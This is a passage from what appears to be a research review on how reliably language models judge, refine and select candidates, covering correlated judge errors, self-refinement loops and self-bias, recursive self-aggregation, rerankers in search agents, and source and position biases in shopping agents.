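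Gemma also made about two thirds of Qwen's errors. A system that picked the right answer whenever either model gave it would still get about 15% of pairs wrong.

Shared errors also limit how much a larger panel can help. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of pairs. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 10.4%. If instead all the judges fail on the same 10% of pairs and make their other errors independently, a majority of three is wrong on about 13%, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 10%.

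Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether hundreds of models made the same errors on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

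Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but this trend gives little reason to expect newer ones to make more varied errors. The best models from two different companies may therefore provide less of a second opinion than they seem to.

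The 60% figure doesn't show directly how well a panel would compare two candidates. Such a comparison has only one wrong answer, so two judges that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same pair. Shared wrong answers do affect a judge that grades other models against its own answers, because it marks them correct when they repeat its mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

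### Who gets no interview

Shared judgments matter in hiring because a rejected candidate can usually apply to another employer, and this helps less if that employer judges candidates the same way. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Every firm was filling the same job, and each one ranked all the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. The researchers counted the applicants who got no interviews.

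If n firms ranked applicants at random, the share of applicants with no interview would be 0.75ⁿ, which is 24% for five firms and 0.3% for 20. If all the firms used one model and got the same ranking from it, the share would be 75% however many firms there were. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, roughly the same share as with five or six firms ranking at random.

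Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case 20 accurate judges would have rejected them too. To measure error more directly, Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with ratings they had made by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This suggests that the two models shared many of their misjudgments, although the figure may be too high because a mistake in a human rating would appear as an error by both models.

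### Judging work that has no answer key

In all the selection experiments above, someone could check whether a solution was correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models do better than chance when nobody can check, by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals where, after the discussion, a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches that researcher's preference.

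Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match 77% of these preferences, based on comparing scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The margin of error is about ten points, so this is only narrowly better than chance. All the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of agents, scored within the range that guessing could produce. The lowest score was about 41%.

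A judge that is right 60% of the time isn't much use in a knockout with one vote per match. The best of eight proposals would survive three rounds 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the winners were random. Real pools might be harder to judge, because the test includes only pairs that a researcher considered clearly different. Extra votes would help only on pairs where the model picks the better proposal more than half the time, and an average of 60% doesn't show how many of those there are.

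These results don't mean that models lack research judgment in general. A model may be much better at designing a good experiment, for example, than at predicting which of two proposals an experienced researcher will prefer.

Part of the error on the safety proposals came from the order in which they were shown. Swapping the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues corrected for this by averaging each model's answers over both orders, but most models still did no better than chance.

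They also found an error that more votes would probably make worse. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. The judging models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did, especially when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, its choices matched theirs on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

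Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. That is only about three pairs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Removing the question is still more promising than taking more votes with it left in, because the question is a likely cause of the error.

Longer reasoning may also change which proposal a model prefers, whereas voting only makes its existing preference more decisive. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats.

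The researchers' own judgments contained both kinds of error. They agreed with one another on 53% of pairs before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so discussion by itself didn't produce a consensus. Agreement after the discussions was higher, at 68%, where a researcher felt strongly confident. From the conversations, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal, which a second reading could correct. They attributed another 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. Asking the same researcher again probably wouldn't change either of those.

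## Whether repeated self-refinement settles, and on what

When a model repeatedly revises its own work, the work tends to change little after the first few rounds, even though there is nearly always another way to phrase a sentence. That may be fine for an abstract, but on a maths problem, settling helps only if the answer is right by then.

### Revising an abstract ten times

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference, ten times each. To measure how much each revision changed, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version, Vₜ, into the next:

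Δₜ = edit distance between Vₜ and Vₜ₊₁ / length of the longer version

As before, an exact fixed point is a text that a revision leaves unchanged, and an approximate one changes very little (Δ below 2%) in two revisions in a row. The researchers ran the experiment at the model's default temperature, which makes its word choice partly random, and at temperature zero, which removes most of that randomness.

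| | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of revisions before that | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Texts that reached an exact fixed point | 94% | 100% |
| Average number of revisions before that | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Texts that the tenth revision left unchanged | 56% | 92% |

The last row shows that even an "exact" fixed point may not last. At the default temperature, 94% of the texts came through at least one revision unchanged, but the tenth revision altered 44% of all the texts. If revision is partly random, a text that one revision leaves unchanged may be altered by the next. Even at temperature zero, the tenth revision altered four texts that an earlier revision had left unchanged. A deterministic process would have kept returning those texts unchanged, so the model's output must still have varied slightly.

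For the default temperature, this curve fits the average size of the edits:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

At the first revision (t = 0), the curve gives 0.0585 + 0.0070, or about 6.6% of the text. At the fourth (t = 3), it gives 0.0037 + 0.0070, or about 1.1%. The first term shrinks by 60% with each revision, while the second stays at 0.7%. Since 0.7% is below the 2% tolerance, a text can count as settled while the model is still making small changes to it. The fit is close (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three adjustable parameters can easily fit ten averages that fall and then level off.

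The instructions also favoured settling. Wu and colleagues told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal, avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and make only genuine improvements. A request for a bolder rewrite might have kept the text changing for longer.

In some systems, a rule like this accounts for all of the stability. In one run reported in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of 1,319 school maths problems before revision and the same 533 afterwards. The model voted to keep 869 of its answers, and the system kept another 432 by default.

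The evidence that the abstracts got better comes from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judging ten texts. It compared the original, the first revision and the tenth, picked the tenth every time, and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness, style and technical fidelity.

These scores are somewhat hard to reconcile with the edits. Average conciseness rose by 0.3 points out of 5 with the first revision and by 0.8 over the next nine, although texts at this setting settled after an average of 1.4 revisions. A few late edits may have made a big difference, or the judge may have favoured whichever version looked final. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would have been a stronger test.

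The study can't show what repeated revision does to mistakes. The model had to preserve every claim and number, so if it followed its instructions, a wrong result would stay in the abstract even as the writing became clearer.

### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether models can correct their own mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which showed that models could evaluate text against written principles. *Self-Refine* then repeated self-criticism in a loop and reported better results on a range of tasks. Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

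Both results are possible because revision can correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Two of the models in Zhang's experiments show how much the starting accuracy matters.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
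|---|---|---|
| Right at first (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (h) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its mistakes and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had started with far more right answers than mistakes.

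Accuracy does not change when a = r/(r + h). If both rates stayed the same across passes, repeated revision would move accuracy towards that level, whether it started above or below. The level is about 65% for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one.

Individual answers would keep changing, though. Once the smaller model reached 65% accuracy, each further pass would turn about 12% of all its answers from right to wrong and correct the same number of others. Average accuracy would hold steady, but someone with a single question could get a different answer depending on when the loop stopped. In practice, the rates probably wouldn't stay constant, since the mistakes left after several passes are likely to be the hard ones.

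Zhang tested a single revision with 29 open-weight models. It lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Eleven models also revised the same first answers to the reading questions under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral one. Pressing a model harder to switch its answer added more spoiled answers than corrected ones.

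### When a model approves its own revisions

A loop could avoid some of this damage by comparing each revision with the previous version and keeping the better one. But if the same model makes the comparison, it may accept changes that aren't improvements.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied a loop of this kind with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. A model wrote a text, criticised and scored it, and revised it. The loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. The researchers defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the text's true score:

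self-bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score), summed over n texts

In one example, a Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed diabetes. A human and GPT-4 both scored the translation −11 on a scale from −25 to 0. After two revisions, the translation still mentioned rats and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it 0, meaning a perfect translation.

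In a larger check, a graduate student graded 50 of each model's translations from Yoruba before revision and again after ten rounds. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, but the student found no measurable improvement in the translations. This evidence is limited to one grader and one language pair, though an automatic measure of translation quality gave a similar result.

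Some of this growth would occur even if the judge had no preference for its own work, because selecting the highest score favors versions that the judge overrates by chance. Suppose ten revisions leave the quality of a text unchanged, and the judge's scores vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. A loop that always keeps the highest-scoring version ends up with the highest of 11 scores, which is about 1.6 too high on average.

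Another of the experiments fits this explanation. When LLaMA2-7B selected whichever of its own translations it rated highest, its self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. But chance can't be the whole cause, because the models overrated their output before any selection.

Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand. On a task that required a text to include about 30 given concepts, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all of them rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth revision, then stalled. A missing concept is presumably harder to spot when only one or two are missing than when most are.

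### What has changed with newer models

At least some models can now correct their own reasoning, despite the claim that models can't. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-4B, a small model without a long reasoning mode, refine its own answers for ten steps. Its score rose on all six tests, by 12 percentage points on one mathematics competition but by less than two on programming and on graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Extra passes may partly make up for the reasoning that other models do before their first answer.

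Self-refinement appears less effective on harder and more varied problems. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and advanced mathematics. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Changes for proprietary reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6.

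These models had plenty of room to improve, so high starting accuracy doesn't explain the small gains. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding what needs correction. How well self-correction works also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its answers effectively on a mathematics competition it already handled reasonably well, but gained only 0.8 points on the broader test.

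*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that asking a model to revise without giving it new information is much like asking it to answer again. Revision had a roughly neutral effect on tasks with objective answers. On subjective tasks, it made the answers less varied, which matters if a user wants several different drafts.

A loop can also settle too early. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, looked for attractors, which extend the idea of a fixed point to a process with randomness. A set of answers A is an attractor if it meets three conditions:

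- From any answer in A, the chance that the next answer falls outside A is below a small threshold.
- Some answers outside A very probably lead into it after a number of further rounds.
- No smaller set within A meets the first two conditions.

A model in an attractor may keep rewording its solution without trying a different approach. The researchers tested three open-weight models on mathematics and puzzles, using three kinds of loop. Across all 27 combinations, 54% of runs had entered an attractor by their fourth state, counting the first answer as a state. The average for self-refinement alone was 45%.

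To estimate how often self-refinement settles on wrong answers that the model could have avoided, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question that both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, exactly one attractor contained only wrong answers, while the other included a right one. At least 7.7% of the attractors were therefore avoidable failures. The true share could be higher, because the method misses questions on which both runs got stuck on wrong answers.

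Picking one of the three models at random for each call reduced the share of runs that entered an attractor early by 21 percentage points, and the loops found correct answers to more problems. But random mixing also made the loops more likely to abandon a correct answer. In one comparison, the strongest model used alone had higher final accuracy than any simple mixture. A more elaborate schedule that balanced exploration against staying with the strongest model gained about two points on two of the tests.

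Rance and colleagues didn't test frontier models, and the strongest models in the other experiments are at least a year old. None of these newer experiments measured self-bias directly, so it isn't clear whether current models would still overrate their own work more with each revision.

### What outside feedback adds

Self-refinement works much better when the system can check the answer. If it revises only answers that fail a perfect test, it never changes a right answer, so h = 0 and accuracy cannot fall. With the recovery rates in the earlier table, one such pass would raise Llama-3.1-70B from 89.3% to 93.1%, whereas unrestricted revision lowered it to 88.2%. Llama-3.1-8B would benefit less from the test, reaching 46.3% with it compared with 43.0% without it, because the model had few right answers to lose.

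Real tests are rarely perfect, and a program that passes an incomplete set becomes a fixed point of the loop even if it is incorrect.

If a test also shows what went wrong, revision should correct a larger share of mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 error reports from another system that could see a reference translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but no corrections. On the sentence about the mice, GPT-4 replaced the mention of rats after one report, and the human's mark rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. External feedback also improved translations in general and reduced self-bias.

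The effect was even larger in RefineBench. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 which checklist items it had missed, its score rose almost 80 points to 98.4% in five turns. This mostly shows that the model can follow detailed instructions, because the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes more generally that gains from external feedback don't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

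If no test is available, a system can try to predict from the first answer whether revision will help. Zhang trained such predictors on features such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the predictor selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and following the predictor lost all of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. A designer would have to compare the predictor with always revising and never revising on the task at hand.

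A model most needs outside information when it lacks a fact. As the survey notes, it can't find missing knowledge by criticising its own answer.

### Combining many solutions

Self-refinement gives the model only one solution to build on. Recursive self-aggregation, the method that Venkatraman and colleagues propose, refines a whole pool of them:

1. The model writes N separate solutions to a problem.
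2. For each place in the next pool, the system draws K solutions at random from the current pool.
3. The model reads those K solutions and writes an improved one, which takes that place.
4. After the system has repeated the second and third steps several times, it picks a solution at random from the last pool.

Setting N and K to 1 gives ordinary self-refinement. There is no scoring step, so good solutions spread only if the model recognises and reuses them as it writes.

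For example, the researchers asked for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only one of four solutions used the fact that no even number ends in 1, which leaves far fewer divisors to check. The combined solution included that step, arranged the remaining divisors in a new table and reached the right answer, 103.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved with N = 16, K = 4 and ten steps. The majority vote used about as many calls, but self-refinement used far fewer.

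| Method | AIME mathematics | HMMT mathematics | LiveCodeBench programming | Graduate-level multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement, ten steps | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote among 160 answers | 68.3 | 35.0 | Not tested | 48.2 |
| Combining four answers once | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

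The method also helped a stronger model, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

Venkatraman and colleagues checked whether the pool was converging by turning each solution to the AIME problems into a list of numbers representing its content, then measuring the average distance between solutions. Diversity rose sharply after the first round of combining, then fell steadily. The initial rise may occur because the first solutions are all based on the same question, whereas each later one is also based on its own random set of earlier solutions. Those sets have more in common as the rounds continue.

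Larger values of K made the pool converge faster, and larger pools stayed more diverse. On the mathematics problems, the share of pools with at least one right answer hardly changed over the rounds, while the average accuracy of the solutions rose toward that share, so the method was mostly spreading right answers that the first pool already contained. On programming problems, the share fell by 6% to 8%, which means some pools lost all their right answers.

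### When a rare mistake spreads

Buvanesh and colleagues tested this method on programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B and found that increasing the first pool from 8 answers to 128 lowered final accuracy by six percentage points, even though it used about 16 times as much compute. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer for the method to spread, but the gap between final accuracy and pass@N grew from about 12 points to 26.

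Venkatraman and colleagues saw small drops on two tests when they enlarged the pool to 32. They suggested that good ideas take longer to spread through a large pool, in which case more rounds should help. But in the newer experiment, accuracy levelled off for every pool size, at a lower level for the larger pools.

Buvanesh and colleagues traced part of the problem to a mistake that the model copied. The task was to write a complete Python program in one reply, but a few replies tried to call an outside tool to test the code. No tool was available, and 95% of these replies scored zero. On one problem, their share rose from 5.8% of the first pool of 128 replies to 40% of the last.

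For example, suppose each prompt shows four solutions drawn at random from a large pool in which 5.8% contain tool calls. About 21% of prompts will then include at least one of these. If more than 27% of those prompts produce a new solution with a tool call, the share of solutions with tool calls grows, even if the other prompts never produce any.

Small pools can avoid the problem by chance. At the same starting rate, 62% of pools of eight would contain no tool calls, while nearly every pool of 128 would contain some. This is consistent with the experiment, in which tool calls stayed rare with a pool of eight. But it can't be the only reason larger pools did worse. The test has 131 problems, so a single problem accounts for less than one of the six points.

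The researchers then added a filter. After each round, the same model scored the solutions in random groups, and only the higher-scoring half could appear in the next round's prompts. On the problem with the tool calls, these replies almost disappeared, and final accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the programming test, larger pools now did better than smaller ones.

Repeated filtering therefore stopped a mistake from growing, contrary to the pessimistic view that it makes mistakes worse. It worked because the model copied tool calls when writing solutions but gave the copied calls low scores when judging them. In the translation loop, however, GPT-4 approved the errors it had written, so keeping the higher-scoring version did not protect against them.

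## How early cuts limit the final choice in agentic search

In self-refinement, a model works on answers it wrote itself. A search agent has to find its candidates first, so it can lose the best one before any judge evaluates it.

*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used loop. The agent works out what it still needs to know, sends a query to a search tool and reads the results. It adds them to its running notes, then either searches again or writes its answer. If a reranker sits between the search tool and the agent, the agent sees only the few documents that the reranker keeps.

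An agent looking for the best study of school start times and sleep could lose it at four points. The search engine may not return it, the reranker may leave it out, the agent may pass over it when making notes, or the agent may pick another study at the end.

If each of these four cuts keeps the best study 95% of the time, the study survives all four 81% of the time (0.95⁴). At 90% per cut, it survives 66% of the time. For it to survive all four 95% of the time, each cut would have to keep it 98.7% of the time.

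This arithmetic assumes that errors at different cuts are independent. Suppose each of the four cuts, on its own, would drop the best study in 5% of searches. If all four fail on the same searches, the total loss is 5%, and if they always fail on different ones, it is 20%. Shared errors therefore reduce the total loss in a sequence of cuts, because a study can only be lost once, even though they make a panel of judges less useful.

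### When another search can help

A reranker, like any other selector, is limited to the candidates it receives. In *RidgeRank* (Yang and Zhao, 2026), the search stage passes on 20 pages, and the reranker can change only their order. An agent can add candidates by searching again.

Suppose an agent runs two queries, each with a 70% chance of finding the best study. If the queries fail independently, the agent misses the study only 9% of the time. But if the second query just rewords the first, it may miss the study for the same reason.

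The agent stops searching when it judges that it has enough information, so it can settle for a fairly good study before finding the best one. No query can find a study that is missing from the search engine's index. And if the agent rejected a study because of a stable preference, such as avoiding the website it came from, it may reject the study again the next time it finds it.

### Do longer shortlists help?

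A longer list of search results is more likely to contain the best study, but it also gives the reranker more documents to confuse with it. Suppose the best study is in the top 30 results 90% of the time and in the top 50 93% of the time. If the reranker then keeps it 90% of the time when choosing from 30 and 86% when choosing from 50, the longer list lowers the overall chance of keeping the best study from 81% to 80%.

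*Drowning in Documents* (2024) raised the worry that rerankers can get worse as they score more documents. Liu and colleagues found some support for this with a reranker they trained using rubrics, which list what a good set of documents should provide for a particular query. Some criteria apply to the whole set, such as covering the main aspects of the question without repetition, and others to single documents, such as coming from an authoritative source. The reranker learned to pick sets that met these criteria and doesn't need the rubrics after training.

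The researchers tested lists of the top 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 search results. Longer lists generally improved the final answers up to about 30 documents on WebWalkerQA, which tests an agent on questions about information spread across web pages, and up to about 40 on HotpotQA, where the system searches only once. Beyond those points, the gains levelled off or reversed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that most relevant documents have already appeared by then, and that very long prompts make the reranker less accurate. Its training may also matter, because the training lists had 10 to 40 documents, not 50. That wouldn't explain a limit of 30, but the WebWalkerQA test had only 200 questions, so a small drop there could be due to chance.

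These results don't establish a general limit of 30 or 40. The knockout tournaments described earlier became more accurate as the pool grew to 64 candidates, so the useful length probably depends on how the judge compares candidates.

Which documents reach the agent matters more than how many do. With 30 search results per query, Liu and colleagues' reranker raised the average score on four research tests from 54.0 without reranking to 60.1. The next-best reranker scored 57.5. On a set of health questions, the agent made 2.9 search calls per question with Liu and colleagues' reranker and 3.4 with the next-best one. Since its answers also improved, the agent doesn't seem to have stopped searching too early.

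Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* that a shorter list can work better on questions that require several facts. A reranker called SetR, which chooses documents as a set, kept an average of 2.75 documents, and 25.1% of the answers matched the reference exactly. The match rate was 18.6% with the top five search results and no reranking, and 19.9% with a standard reranker that always kept five.

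In longer research tasks, there was no clear link between the number of documents and quality. The agent scored 70.5 with 29 documents from SetR and 70.3 with 20 from another reranker, MonoT5. With 21 documents and no reranking, it scored 67.1.

### Keeping the search engine's score

A reranker's score usually replaces the search engine's, which can waste information. Yang and Zhao instead put both scores on a common scale and rank by a weighted average, (1 − w)b + ws, where b is the search engine's score and s is the reranker's. The best weight depends on how strongly each score correlates with relevance, c_b and c_s, and on how strongly the two scores correlate with each other, ρ:

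w* = (c_s − ρc_b) / ((c_b + c_s)(1 − ρ))

This formula applies if each score adds information that the other lacks. For the search engine's score, that means c_b must be greater than ρc_s.

Suppose the reranker's score has a correlation of 0.6 with relevance and the search engine's has 0.4. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.2, the best weight on the reranker is 0.65, and the combined score has a correlation of 0.66 with relevance. If that correlation is 0.5 instead, the best combination reaches only 0.61, because the search engine's score adds little new information.

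The weighted average also lets a system use an earlier score without showing it to the later judge, which avoids the risk of herding.

### From the first search to the last

Jiang and colleagues also tracked an agent over repeated rounds of searching. The agent worked on 200 research questions, and each version of the experiment used a different reranker to select its documents. A language model scored the documents selected in each round on nine qualities, including relevance, repetition and completeness. The table shows the average score out of 100 for some of the rerankers.

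| Reranker | First search | Last search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.23 | 34.11 | −1.12 |
| Setwise | 38.05 | 34.86 | −3.19 |
| RankLlama | 35.35 | 30.64 | −4.71 |
| ReasonRank | 36.53 | 35.87 | −0.66 |
| MonoT5 | 35.63 | 35.54 | −0.09 |
| SetR | 34.31 | 34.35 | +0.04 |

Scores fell for nine of the ten rerankers, though MonoT5's barely moved. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent's shift from broad queries, which many documents can answer, to searches for specific missing facts, for which there are fewer good documents.

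The results without a reranker support this explanation. Their relevance score fell from 30.0 to 21.8, so the search engine itself was returning less relevant documents. The overall scores reflect only part of this drop because they also include qualities such as the absence of contradictions, which hardly changed.

Harder searches may not be the only explanation, though. Between the first and last rounds, Setwise's lead over no reranking shrank from 2.8 points to less than one, and the number of rerankers scoring below the unranked results rose from one to three. The rerankers may have struggled more with the later queries, but their last-round scores aren't directly comparable. Different documents early on can lead an agent to write different queries, so by the last round the rerankers were no longer choosing from the same results.

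The paper's main text describes scores falling steadily from round to round, but its detailed results don't quite fit this. For five of the ten rerankers, and for search without a reranker, the average score over all rounds was lower than both the first-round and last-round scores. This suggests that scores dipped in the middle rounds, although longer searches may have counted for more in the average.

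A later search can score worse on its own and still recover documents that the first search missed. Without a reranker, the documents from the first search scored 14.8 for completeness, while the documents from all searches combined scored 22.3. With ReasonRank, completeness rose from 15.8 to 25.9.

### Giving every reranker the same documents

*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) separates reranking from retrieval by giving several rerankers identical pools. The pools were 345 groups of eight news articles, and professional editors had collected each group around a single topic. The query was the first sentence of the editors' summary. Three language models and a standard keyword method, which scores documents by the words they share with the query, ranked each group.

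The models' rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 with the keyword ranking, which means they ordered about 30% to 40% of article pairs differently. GPT-5-mini's top five articles overlapped with one another more than the keyword method's did, while Llama 3.1 8B's overlapped less. Every method ranked the same eight articles, so these differences came from the ranking. They would affect an agent with room for only a few documents, because a reranker might fill two places with nearly the same report.

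The experiment can't show which reranker was best, because Arat and Sefer had no human ratings of relevance and each model ranked each pool only once. All three models' top articles contained fewer of the query's words than the keyword method's did, which is expected because the keyword method looks for those words.

Jiang and colleagues' work suggests that differences between rerankers may matter less once an agent controls the search. When every reranker chose from the same 20 documents, overall scores ranged from 36.4 without reranking to 45.9 for SetR. In the agent experiment, scores ranged only from 35.3 to 38.2, and SetR came seventh of 11. The two tests used different questions and search engines, so the agent loop may not be the only reason for the narrower range. Jiang and colleagues suspect part of the problem is that the reranker isn't given information about what the agent has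 already found.

### Choosing by source

An agent may also reject a good candidate because of the website it came from. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Source Preference in the Wild* with 12 models that ran their own web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. After each query, a model saw up to ten results and could select some of them or search again. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing the result's source.

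The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also tested every result in every position in the list, so position couldn't explain the differences. All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in each domain, and they largely agreed on which. For example, ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

These preferences often outweighed the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one. If the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent selected the worse one 68% of the time in the median case. The figure was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both were neutral.

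The researchers tested whether the models preferred certain sites only because those sites published more helpful descriptions. They took pairs of results that met the same requirements and swapped only the displayed sources. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models chose a result when it carried a preferred source than when it carried an avoided one.

| Model | Products | Hotels | Papers |
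|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

A difference of 27 points means that the models chose the result with the preferred label about 64% of the time and the other result about 36%. The effect was positive for all 12 models in every domain, though a few of the hotel results, including Gemini's, weren't statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the label itself affects the choice, but the models compared only two results at a time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a full list.

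A source can be useful evidence, since a user may reasonably care about a shop's reliability or a journal's standards without mentioning them. The models also seem to use the source to fill in missing facts. When product descriptions left out the price, some models treated a preferred shop as cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preferred shop's share in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points.

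Training can create the same habit. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop. When one shop's label appeared on the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally suitable.

Telling the models that the source had no relation to price made almost no difference. Hiding web addresses and source names weakened the preferences but didn't remove them, and it would also hide legitimate evidence of quality. If the same preference affects which results an agent opens, records and finally picks, it could compound in the way described for hiring.

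### Position and sales cues at the final pick

A product's position on a page often comes from an earlier ranking. If an agent favours certain positions, as many rerankers do, that ranking can influence the final choice even if it removes no candidates.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each. The table shows how often each model would choose the product in a given position if all eight were identical, calculated from their estimates. Without position bias, each product would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen.

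| Model | Most favoured place | Chance | Least favoured place | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Instructing the models to ignore position did little to reduce these effects. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data. Telling the models to focus on price made them more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. A shop can't reliably design around the bias, because an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top.

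*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports over 80,000 trials with 17 models. Each agent could read two product pages in separate tabs before adding one product to its basket. When the products had equal ratings, 12 models were significantly more likely to choose the one they viewed second. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first, while GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant order effect.

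Ratings had a larger effect. For 14 of the models, having the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points. When ratings were equal, price often decided the choice. When prices were equal too, most models responded strongly to added sales phrases, such as a claim that the product was a best seller.

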